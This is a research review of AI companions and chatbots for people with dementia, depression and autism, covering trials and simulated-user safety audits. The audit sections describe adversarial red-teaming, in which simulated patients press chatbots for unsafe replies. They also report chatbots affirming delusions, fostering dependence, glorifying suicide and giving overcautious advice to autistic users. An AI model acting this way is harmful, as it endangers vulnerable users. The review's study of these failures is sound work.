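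*MindTalker* (Xygkou, Ang and colleagues, 2024) tested a companion voice app based on GPT-4. Therapists and dementia experts helped design the app, and eight people with early-stage dementia used it for a month or more. In interviews, they said they enjoyed the novelty but wanted deeper and more consistent conversations, and that the app couldn't replace people. It had trouble connecting facts to a user's own history. Users also needed new topics about the future, because the app was designed for reminiscence and kept returning to the past.

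*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* suggests that people can like a companion robot without any measurable improvement in their mood. Five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis lived with the robot for 18 months. Their scores on psychological scales did not improve consistently, but they enjoyed talking to it and four wanted to keep it. Enjoyment may be reason enough for someone their age to have one, but it isn't evidence that the robot treats depression or loneliness.

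A planned Australian pilot is expected to measure loneliness. According to its ANZCTR registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) skilled companion for people in assisted living facilities*, residents will talk to a character called Viv on a tablet or human-sized screen for four weeks. They will have at least two supervised 15-minute sessions a week and can also use Viv alone at any time. The entry lists the study as not yet recruiting. The study has no control group, and residents may be cognitively healthy or have up to moderate dementia. An average improvement could therefore come mostly from people without dementia, or from the researchers' visits.

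These studies are too small to rule out serious but uncommon harms. *Digital Companions for Dementia Care* (2026), a scoping review by Chiu, identifies difficulty in telling an AI's replies from a person's as a recurring problem. This can have grave consequences, as in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man who died after setting out to meet a chatbot character. In an article summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, Julian De Freitas warns that agreeable replies could reinforce the delusions that some people with dementia have. The Eva study found fewer delusions after sessions with a robot, but Eva was helping to deliver structured therapy, and an open-ended chatbot might have a different effect. De Freitas wants regulators to require trials of the products that companies sell, which may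 behave differently from research prototypes.

### Photographs, music and familiar voices

Reminiscence therapy uses photographs, music and other reminders of the past to start a conversation. Generative AI could in principle create these reminders, such as a picture of a childhood street or a message in a daughter's voice. All forty studies in Chan and colleagues' review used AI only to present or discuss existing material.

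The chatbot Elisabot generates questions about a user's own photographs. Only four people tested it, two of whom had mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's. All four enjoyed it, but the two with impairment found it hard to remember some of the answers. A question such as "Who is standing next to you?" can become a memory test, whereas a comment such as "That looks like a happy day" would let the person respond however they liked.

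Fifteen people with Alzheimer's or a related dementia tried musical activities led by a humanoid robot. They accepted the system readily, but the study found that volume and visibility needed improvement. The study tested usability, so it does not show whether the sessions improved anyone's mood, or whether machine-composed music would mean as much to people as songs they knew.

The closest system to a simulated relative is MemoryCompanion, which Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. It combines GPT-3.5 with a personalised face and voice to make the conversation feel familiar. No trial has validated it, so it is hard to know whether a familiar voice would calm a frightened person or make them look for the relative they think they heard.

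Language models also produce false statements. Omidi and colleagues consider this a particular danger in dementia, because people with the condition are less able to judge whether what they hear is true. No study here measured the effects of false statements about the person's own past, so the consequences are conjecture. If a chatbot wrongly says that the sea was calm on a holiday in 1962, there is probably no effect. If it mentions a brother who never existed, the person may spend the afternoon asking why he doesn't visit. If it speaks of a dead husband as if he were alive, a carer would have to either correct it, causing fresh grief, or go along with it.

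Simulating a relative carries greater risks, whether or not the deception is acceptable. A simulation using a copy of a daughter's voice might say she will come on Sunday because a daughter would be likely to say that. The real daughter would not know about the promise, and her mother might forget who made it but still feel let down.

Researchers could study this without deliberately planting false memories. They could give a system facts the family had checked, count how often it added other claims, and see whether the person repeated any of them a week later. They would also need to record the person's mood for at least half an hour after each session, as in the film studies.

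### Relief for carers

The best evidence for chatbots in dementia care concerns carers. In the 274-person trial across 43 countries, carers who used an automated education programme called PDC30 were less depressed (0.37 SD) and felt less burdened (0.34 SD) after a month than those on a waiting list. The gap largely closed once the waiting group also received the programme. In a pilot of CareHeroes, an app with a chatbot, carers' depression was lower after three months, but the pilot had no comparison group and the finding is based on about 12 people.

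Such relief is valuable in itself, and it may well also benefit the person with dementia, because a rested carer is less likely to lose their temper. However, the PDC30 results concern only the carers. Some products might help one and harm the other. For example, a robot that keeps a resident quiet all afternoon gives staff a break but may leave the resident lonelier.

Carers also supply many of the ratings of people with dementia. A carer who feels less harassed after a robot arrives may rate a resident's shouting as milder even if the resident shouts as often as before, and the trial would record an improvement in the resident. This could have happened in the Kabochan trial, where carers' distress changed first. Video recordings reduce the problem, but the people who code them can often see the robot, as in the autism trials.

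A robot can also give carers more time to talk to residents. In a Japanese nursing home, a remotely operated robot led group exercises for 21 residents, most of them severely impaired. The robot demonstrated the movements, so staff could help and talk to residents individually. After two weeks, staff spent 6.3% of their time on the floor talking with residents, up from 3.6%. The increase was not statistically significant, but measuring conversation time is a good way to find out whether a robot adds to human contact or replaces it.

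### Mild impairment and advanced dementia

Chan and colleagues recommend text chatbots for people with mild cognitive impairment, who can still read and type. They suggest robots or systems that combine speech, pictures and touch for people with moderate dementia, and chatbots that support the carer when dementia is advanced. This advice is sensible for cognitive training, but a person with advanced dementia may still enjoy something that no longer improves their memory. Residents in the PARO trial scored an average of only about 7 out of 30 on a cognitive test, yet they showed more pleasure with the robot than with usual care.

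People with advanced dementia do not all respond the same way, though. *Social robots in advanced dementia* (2015) tested the robots PARO and NAO with 101 residents of a Spanish nursing home. Apathy improved in both robot groups. In the NAO group, scores fell on the standard Mini-Mental State Examination but not on a version for people with severe impairment. The researchers assigned whole living units to groups according to severity, so the groups may have been declining at different rates anyway.

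Generalising from trials with mildly impaired people is especially risky for voice companions, which could work well in those trials but often misunderstand people with dementia. In one benchmark that Omidi and colleagues cite, speech-recognition software got about 21% of words wrong for speakers with dementia, compared with 8% for healthy older people. The error rate for speakers with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from the rate for healthy speakers.

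Misunderstandings can damage trust. When 20 people with dementia tried Anne, a talking character on a screen, speech-recognition failures made them less willing to use it, though they got on well with its touchscreen. Yet residents of a Japanese nursing home, some of whom had advanced dementia, talked to one or two small robots for an average of nearly 13 minutes, even though the software made errors on more than three-quarters of the words. The robots followed a fixed pattern of asking a question, listening and giving a general response. People can evidently enjoy talking to a robot that understands very little of what they say, but a system that is supposed to notice when someone says they are in pain or want to die would need to understand much more.

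### Evidence from conversations between people

Developers often justify these systems with research on care and conversation provided by people. Sheehy and colleagues cite evidence that reminiscence therapy may reduce depression in care-home residents. They also cite evidence that training staff to offer personal activities and more social contact improved residents' quality of life. AI-CONECT, a chatbot for older adults with mild cognitive impairment, follows the protocol of I-CONECT, a trial in which people led the conversations. The chatbot is meant to reach more people than human conversation partners have time to talk to.

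That research is a good reason to test a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot works, because a chatbot may ask the same questions without providing whatever made the calls helpful. A person who telephones every week may remember what the resident said last time, notice a change in the resident's voice, and tell someone if they are worried. The resident also knows that another person has chosen to spend time with them.

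Few studies directly compare robots with people, and those are small. In a pilot with 14 people with Alzheimer's, participants were more engaged and attentive with a NAO robot than with a caregiver, but performed identically on the memory tasks. In a Canadian study, 19 people with Alzheimer's generally liked talking to a robot called Ludwig, but these conversations were shorter and had more misunderstandings than those with people. A more useful trial would compare loneliness among residents given a chatbot, residents given a human caller for the same amount of time, and residents given usual care. If the chatbot did worse than the caller but better than usual care, it could still help residents who have nobody to call them.

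## Tests of chatbots with simulated vulnerable users

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to someone with severe depression by having a language model play that person, repeating the conversation hundreds of times and reading the chatbot's replies. Giving the chatbot to a real person with severe depression just to see whether it makes them worse would be unethical, and trials such as Therabot's exclude people in crisis. The simulated conversations are evidence of what chatbots write, but researchers have to infer how a reader would feel.

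### How a simulated test works

One of the most fully documented tests is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. It has five steps, and most similar tests follow the same outline:

1. Clinicians write a profile of the user. In one profile, a depressed person has been cancelling plans, skipping therapy and avoiding people, and keeps checking whether it is okay to take a break from all of it.
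2. A language model receives the profile as instructions and writes the user's messages.
3. The chatbot under test sees only those messages and replies to them. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply.
4. Another model, the judge, scores the replies against written definitions of harmful behaviour.
5. Clinicians score a sample of the replies, and the researchers compare their scores with the judge's.

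A simulated user can be too easy or too difficult for the chatbot. According to *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), most existing simulated patients willingly disclose clinical information when asked, whereas a depressed person may say they are just tired. SIM-VAIL's simulated users are deliberately difficult, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw an unsafe reply out of the chatbot. A high failure rate therefore shows that this kind of pressure works, but not how often depressed people apply it.

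### EmoEval and the 34.4% figure

EmoEval, the testing half of the system presented in *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), is meant to measure the simulated user's mood as well as the chatbot's behaviour. The other half, EmoGuard, advises the chatbot during a conversation. In EmoEval, GPT-4o plays a patient with depression, delusions or psychosis, using core beliefs and habits curated by clinical psychologists. It fills in the same questionnaire before and after talking to a character on Character.AI for ten rounds.

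The four characters were a man possessed by a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna, and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. All were popular, with more than 5 million recorded interactions each. Qiu and colleagues tested them in two of the platform's dialogue styles, Meow and Roar. Three simulated patients with each condition had eight conversations with each character in each style, for a total of 576 conversations.

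| Simulated condition | Questionnaire | Score rose, Meow style | Score rose, Roar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | PHQ-9 | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusion | Peters Delusions Inventory | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The abstract reports deterioration in "more than 34.4%" of simulations. That is the lowest of the six figures in the table, which average about 59%. However, even a one-point increase counted as deterioration. Qiu and colleagues treat a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful. In the Roar style, 10 of the 96 depression conversations led to a rise that large, seven of them with Volkov.

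When GPT-4o fills in the PHQ-9 for the second time as a simulated patient, it receives the chat history, so it is in effect predicting what such a patient would say after such a conversation. Even a 5-point rise in the score is therefore not a change in anyone's mood. The questionnaire covers sleep, appetite and other symptoms over the past two weeks, but the simulated patient has not slept or eaten and has only had ten rounds of conversation. If a fictional chief executive has just been contemptuous, a higher score is the obvious prediction. Only a comparison with real patients could establish whether that prediction is accurate.

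The very high rates for delusion could partly reflect how GPT-4o answers that questionnaire. A simple control would be to have the simulated patient discuss recipes for ten rounds and then answer it again. If its score also rose after most of those conversations, the characters would explain little of the increase.

The transcripts are more useful than the scores because they show a real product's replies, while the scores depend on a simulated patient's answers. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for recurring problems in the transcripts, and it found characters reinforcing negative beliefs about the self, encouraging isolation and adopting harsh tones.

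### SIM-VAIL's results for depression

SIM-VAIL avoids the questionnaire problem by scoring only the chatbot. The simulated users have one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). They also have one of six intents:

- to have a harmful belief confirmed;
- to get permission for, or help with, something risky;
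- to get reassurance that lets them avoid a problem;
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally;
- to hear that their symptoms are nothing serious;
- to have their suffering or extreme state admired.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 user profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk and on overall "concerning behavior".

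Average concern was highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive–compulsive disorder. Depressed users were particularly likely to get concerning replies when they glorified their suffering, played down their symptoms or tried to depend on the chatbot. Replies to those who glorified their suffering did more to enable self-harm. When depressed users had other intents, the typical problems were dependence, avoidance and too much reassurance.

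Such replies fit the pattern SIM-VAIL is named after, vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. Earlier evidence that chatbots affirm users' plans came from general requests for advice. SIM-VAIL extends that evidence to simulated users who write as though they are depressed. It is still conjecture that this affirmation makes depressed readers worse.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning. Healthy users who want agreement usually have more reasonable beliefs to agree with, so the same tendency to agree does less damage. I would therefore not conclude that chatbots treat ill people worse, but the comparison shows that a test limited to healthy users would miss much of the problem.

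Concern also grew as conversations went on, though more gradually in depression than in mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others deteriorated slowly. In some the chatbot went wrong early and stayed wrong, and in others it recovered. The judge scored each exchange separately for this analysis, so the rise was not caused by the transcript getting longer and more alarming. But the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and real conversations may not escalate at the same rate.

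Average concern scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 1.02, almost the minimum, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family.

Claude's lead needs checking because Claude models also played the users and judged the conversations. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worsened to 1.9, which was still low. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points more leniently than other models did. A different Claude model scored the conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own replies in the turn-by-turn analysis. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the safest chatbots is stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead.

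### Rewriting one reply

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether one bad reply leads to others by looking for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 for concern. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two suitable conversations. For the other eight chatbots, 518 of 720 conversations contained such a reply followed by at least one more turn.

The researchers then continued each conversation twice, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version that Claude had written. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the calmer version. Over five further turns, concern stayed about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference didn't fade detectably. In another experiment, rewriting the user's message instead also made the chatbot's next reply safer.

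A difference of 0.4 points is small, but it came from changing a single message. It is better evidence for a loop than a rise in concern over time, because the two versions of each conversation were identical up to that message. The simulated user's later messages could also change, so part of the benefit may come from the model playing the user responding cooperatively to a calmer reply. A depressed person might instead feel rebuffed and close the app.

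### How far clinicians agree with the judge

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at only 0.41.

Doctors disagree so much that nobody could match an individual doctor closely. If each doctor's score combines a shared opinion with an independent personal error, a perfect judge of the shared opinion would correlate with a single doctor at √0.41, or about 0.64. SIM-VAIL's judge reached 0.49, about 77% of that maximum. This is respectable and enough for comparing groups of conversations, but it does not show that the judge is as good as a doctor, and single scores are not very reliable.

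The doctors could also all have missed the same things. Only ten gave a specialty, and none was a psychiatrist. The judge's scores agreed more closely with those of one psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, who rated whole conversations (0.73 on a measure that also takes account of how severe the scores are), but Weilnhammer had helped write the profiles. Microsoft AI, which employs one of the researchers, funded the doctors' ratings.

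Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. The correlation here would still be 0.49 if the judge had scored every reply two points too high. The agreement therefore supports claims that one chatbot behaved worse than another more strongly than claims that a particular share of conversations was harmful.

The doctors considered 80% of the simulated users' messages broadly plausible or genuine. They saw one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether the whole conversation was believable. A believable message may still be unusual. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's range is too limited to represent all the ways people with a condition write. They tested the underlying models directly, without the memory, instructions and safety filters that companies may add to their apps.

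### When the tester keeps trying

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had eight models act as counsellors and searched for seven kinds of harm, including blaming the client and encouraging dependence. They distinguished four roles a counsellor might play in the harm, from starting it to going along with it. If the simulated client didn't get a harmful reply, another model revised the approach and tried again, up to five times.

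The search succeeded on the first attempt in 53% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and by the end it had succeeded in 91% to 99.7%. Repetition alone can produce much of this increase. With a 53% chance of success each time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. For encouraging dependence, however, the first attempt already succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases.

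These results also depend on what counts as harm. Lee and colleagues used a five-point severity scale and counted anything from 2 upwards. In one of their severity 2 examples, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counsellor says that exclusion is painful and gently asks whether there could be another explanation. Lee and colleagues classify this as mild gaslighting because it casts doubt on the client's experience. But if the client were becoming paranoid, SIM-VAIL's judge would rate a counsellor who accepted the story as more concerning. The right reply depends on whether the colleagues really are excluding the client, which neither the counsellor nor the judge can check. Human annotators agreed least about examples in the gaslighting category and two others.

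None of these failure rates is the chance that a chatbot will harm a depressed user. That chance is roughly

share of conversations like the test × chance of a bad reply × chance that the reply does harm.

If, for example, 1% of depressed users' conversations resembled the test, the chatbot failed in half of those, and 5% of the failures did harm, one conversation in 4,000 would be harmful. The tests estimate only the failure rate. A more persistent tester could raise that rate from 50% to nearly 100% without changing what happens to users.

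### Making the simulated patient more realistic

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the simulated patient itself. Most simulators give a model a description of a patient and let it improvise. SimAI first turns the description into a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, linked by arrows that show cause and effect. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about problems, which increases isolation and then anxiety. Some connections stay hidden until something in the conversation brings them out.

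The researchers built their training data from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model creates the network and another plays the patient. After a practice conversation, the first model tries to reconstruct the network from what the patient said, and training favours conversations that lead to a reconstruction close to the original.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three other simulators for 15 minutes each. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One praised how it portrayed severe depression with short, exhausted answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure". But it scored lower than the best alternative for staying in role (3.87 versus 4.47) and for challenging the interviewer.

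Li and colleagues caution that a close match between the two networks means that the simulated patient behaves in line with SimAI's own model of the illness, which could be wrong. A simulated patient can also seem realistic to a professional without reacting to a chatbot as a real patient would.

They also used 42 simulated users to test three chatbots for failures linked to delusions, such as agreeing with harmful reasoning. To imitate prolonged use, they filled in earlier parts of the conversations in advance. GPT-4o was the riskiest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest. The result is less informative about depression, but it is somewhat reassuring that a simulator with a very different design also showed large differences between chatbots.

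### Newer chatbots and companion apps

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent chatbots that have detailed results. They ran the tests between May and July 2026 for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They used the public versions of the products, including two companion apps, so the results reflect anything the companies had added to the underlying models.

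Gemma 3, an open model, simulated six people in a suicidal crisis, ranging from teenagers to an older adult. All six were hopeless, withdrawn and socially isolated, and four had a psychiatric diagnosis or a family history of one. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns. The person was thinking about suicide in half of them and had begun to plan it in the other half. GPT-5.4 marked every chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming a harmful belief, minimising the risk or taking the place of human contact.

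| System | Harmful behaviours per conversation, on average | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0 to 17.4 | 58% to 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 28% to 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10% to 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% to 23% |

The ranges cover the two stages of crisis and, for the companion apps, different characters. On Character.AI, Liao and colleagues tested a best friend, a therapist and a bully. The last two rows share one range, and the Gemini average is calculated from the overall average for general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps behaved harmfully at both stages, but were much more likely to glorify suicide or help the person towards it once the person was planning it.

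Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. This figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which made 180 decisions per conversation (nine behaviours in each of 20 replies). If 0.3% of those decisions wrongly marked a harmful behaviour as present, a faultless chatbot would still be marked for at least one in 42% of conversations. But it would average only about 0.5 marks per conversation, so errors at that rate can't explain the averages of 1.4 and 2.1, let alone those of a dozen or more.

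Liao and colleagues had six experts check the definitions of the harmful behaviours. The experts approved most of them, but we can't tell from this how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. The simulated users came from Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, a local variety of English that some chatbots may handle worse than others. I trust the gap between the companion apps and the two safest chatbots, but not the order of those two.

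*Lost in Delusion* (2026) also tested GPT-5.5, along with five other models, using 30 simulated users whose distress followed three different courses, each with and without delusions. This design is useful for depression research because it can separate a chatbot's response to distress from its response to delusions.

### Advice after a user discloses autism

Researchers can test how chatbots treat autistic users by asking for the same advice with and without the sentence "I am autistic", so they don't need a model to play an autistic user. If a difference persists over enough repetitions, it must come from the disclosure.

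Wohn and colleagues tested six models with simulated autistic users. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. In one, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to go or politely decline. The models then produced 120 variations of each dilemma.

Before testing the effect of disclosing autism, the researchers checked that the dilemmas captured the stereotypes. They compared the advice given to users who said they had a stereotyped trait with the advice given to users who claimed the opposite. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared the advice given to users who disclosed autism with the advice given to users who didn't mention it. The whole audit produced about 345,000 answers.

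Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, usually towards avoidance. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time after disclosure and 15.5% of the time without it. Averaged over the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. After disclosure, the models also recommended a familiar choice over a new one more often, and most advised against going on a date or confronting someone more often. Disclosure made little difference to the advice on dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

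Stereotypes don't fully explain these changes. If a model simply assumed that an autistic user was introverted, disclosing autism should have had its largest effects in the same dilemmas as saying one was introverted. The match was fairly close for some models and stereotypes, but weak on average. A model might also be following a general rule to be cautious with anyone who mentions a disability or diagnosis.

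The 11 autistic adults who discussed the results with the researchers disagreed about whether the cautious advice was harmful. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A third participant said the answers read like "neurotypical advice for autistics". Some participants found the same kind of advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

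Explanations affected their judgements too. One participant had assumed that a model was being condescending, but changed their mind after reading its explanation that the advice took the user's comfort into account. The participant's new view may be fairer, or the model may only have written a persuasive justification. Most participants, including some who had strongly criticised the answers, said they would disclose their autism when asking for personal advice.

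It isn't obvious how often a chatbot should tell a tired autistic person to stay at home. Staying at home may prevent exhaustion, but doing so every time could leave the person lonely. In the audit, the models had to choose between two options in response to a single message, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can ask how the person feels about going. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones. The audit would be easy to repeat with newer models, and with "I have depression" or "I have dementia" in place of the statement about autism.

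### Simulated autistic people

A model's portrayal of an autistic person reflects the model's own assumptions. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment, and added the word "autistic" to one student's description. They ran 120 simulations, describing each student as autistic in a quarter of them, and questioned the characters after each conversation.

The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they treated the autistic student differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic characters rated how others treated them at 9.2 out of 10, yet 76% of the time they blamed difficulties on their partner not being autistic. The model generally portrayed autistic characters as struggling and needing accommodation, and non-autistic characters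 as responsible for providing it.

If the same model played an autistic user in a safety test, it might portray the user as too dependent and too grateful. A chatbot that took charge of the user's decisions could then look supportive. Some of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed found this insulting, and the test would not capture that reaction.

One prompt in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (2026) tells a model to play an autistic child of a given age and language level, and to answer the doctor with an "irrelevant response". The options include a wrong answer, a switch to one of the child's interests, confusion of "I" and "you", and repetition of an earlier answer. Some autistic children talk in these ways, but a child might repeat a phrase to calm down, or change the subject because the question was upsetting. A model that picks a response from a list has no such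 reason, so testing a chatbot with it would not show whether the chatbot responds well to a child's distress.

*TD-DPO* describes a test for chatbots that deliver behavioural therapy to autistic children. In one part, GPT-4o plays the child and human experts rate the chatbot's professionalism, language and safety. Another part uses 182 short dialogues to test for sycophancy, which here means praising a wrong answer or following the child onto an unrelated topic. Three small models avoided both mistakes about a third of the time before specialised training and an average of 91% of the time after it.

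That is a large improvement by the standards of this therapy, but other approaches would score the same behaviour differently. For example, the treatment in the Dutch robot trial builds on the child's interests, so a therapist might welcome a sudden remark about trains. Neither part of the test measures whether the child would be happier with a chatbot that kept returning to the exercise. Text also can't represent a child who hardly speaks and shows distress by covering their ears or leaving the room.

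### Simulated people with dementia

Developers have built simulated people with dementia mainly to train carers and clinicians. *DemMA* (2026) describes one that varies with the type and stage of dementia and produces actions as well as words. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes another, focused on everyday care. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate cognitive impairment in finer detail than written instructions allow. Carers can practise with an imperfect simulation, but a test of emotional harm depends much more on how accurate the simulated person's reactions are.

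Memory loss is the hardest part of dementia to simulate. A language model playing someone with dementia can usually access the whole conversation, so any forgetting is acted out from a general notion of what forgetting is like. In the film studies, people with Alzheimer's forgot facts about the films, but the emotions the films caused continued. Researchers could imitate this by removing older messages from the simulated user's input and keeping a separate note of its mood. But they would have to decide how long the mood lasts, so the test could not show whether a conversation causes lasting distress.

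A model simulating a person with dementia may also be too fluent, producing tidy sentences with a few confused facts when a real person may lose the thread, stop halfway through a word or fall silent. This would make the chatbot's task easier than it would be in a care home, especially if the chatbot normally relied on speech recognition.

Simulation is better suited to testing how the chatbot itself behaves. Researchers could check whether it answers the same question as patiently the twentieth time as the first, whether it invents relatives, and what it says when a user speaks of a dead husband as if he were alive. Family carers and people with early dementia could write the situations and judge the replies, including those a general-purpose judge would approve because they sound friendly.

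## Surveys, health records and usage data

Surveys, health records and company logs can help show how many real people have troubling conversations with chatbots and how they feel, which tests with simulated users cannot. But nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so if heavy users are unhappier than others, the chatbot is only one possible reason.

Many users think chatbots help them. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* cites a UK study in which one in three adults had used generative AI for emotional support, and two in three reported a benefit. Such reports are better evidence of immediate comfort than of lasting benefit, because people can't know how they would have felt a month later without the conversation.

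### Depressive symptoms and AI use

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). They drew participants from commercial survey panels that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the US population. They asked how often participants used "artificial intelligence" and measured depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9. Just over half had never used AI, and 10.3% used it at least daily.

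People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62). Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37), so the link did not get steadily stronger with use. These figures are adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, suburb or rural area. Also adjusting for social media use did not change them.

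Among people who used AI at least daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more, the usual cutoff for probable depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment, daily users' odds of scoring that high were 29% greater, which means about five more people in every 100, starting from 25.9%.

The link was significant for personal use but not for work or school use. It appeared only in people aged 25 to 64 and was largest in those over 44, although the paper's summary emphasises younger users. The survey did not distinguish confiding in a chatbot every night from asking it for recipes.

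*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, covered particular uses of AI as well as overall frequency of use. Overall frequency had no association with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), but so did those who used it for writing (0.060) and programming (0.057). Students who used it to search for information had fewer (−0.089). Pressure from coursework is a more likely explanation for the programming result than harm from using AI to program, and something similar could explain the companionship result.

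There are many more surveys, but they add less evidence than you might expect from their number. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most questioned people only once, and 20 used college or university students. Compulsive use was consistently correlated with depression and loneliness, but researchers defined and measured compulsive use in different ways. Part of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes withdrawal as a sign of problematic use, and withdrawing from friends may also raise a person's score on a depression scale.

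### Autistic traits and attachment to ChatGPT

Two surveys have examined whether people with more autistic traits become more attached to chatbots. Autistic traits, such as close attention to detail or discomfort in social situations, vary across the whole population, so these are not studies of autistic people.

Suriano, Fabio and Plebe recruited 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 through WhatsApp contacts and social media for *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*. All used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers measured attachment with a scale designed for brands, replacing the brand with ChatGPT in statements such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT".

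The correlation between autistic traits and attachment was 0.18, so traits accounted for about 3% of the variation in attachment. Someone who scored six points higher on the 50-point trait questionnaire would score about two points higher on the attachment scale. Average attachment was low, at about 22 on a scale whose 12 items should give totals from 12 to 84. The reported minimum was 9, which is below that range, so the scoring or the description contains an error.

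The researchers then used a mediation model, which divides a correlation into possible routes. One route runs through theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, which they tested by asking participants to name emotions from photographs of eyes. Participants 1 SD higher in autistic traits scored 0.29 SD lower on this test, and those who scored 1 SD lower on the test were 0.18 SD more attached. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.052 for this route (interval 0.014 to 0.095). The estimate for the route through social anxiety was 0.021, which could easily be chance. Neither route explains the remaining 0.10 or so.

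A second survey by Suriano and colleagues covered 327 people in the same age range and added measures of loneliness and anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism and weaker theory of mind helped explain the link between autistic traits and attachment to chatbots, but loneliness and social anxiety did not. This gives some support to the conjecture that people with more autistic traits are more likely to see a mind in a chatbot, and counts against the idea that they become attached mainly because they are lonely.

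Both models depend on an order of events that the surveys could not establish. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so attachment might have led them to attribute human qualities to ChatGPT instead of the reverse. Researchers also dispute how well the photograph test measures theory of mind. If trait scores in the first survey followed a normal curve, as reported, only about one participant in ten, or fewer than 30 people, reached the score clinicians commonly use as a cutoff. That is too few to show much about autistic adults, and the surveys included no children. Neither survey tested whether attachment made anyone feel better or worse.

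### A search of Danish psychiatric records

Health records cover people who are already ill, whom trials often exclude. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

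Out of more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 contained one of these terms. They concerned 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. They sorted these patients by their main symptom:

- Delusions were the most common, with 11 patients.
- Six patients had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves.
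- Five had an eating disorder.
- The other 16 were spread over seven categories, including depression, mania and anxiety, with fewer than five in each.

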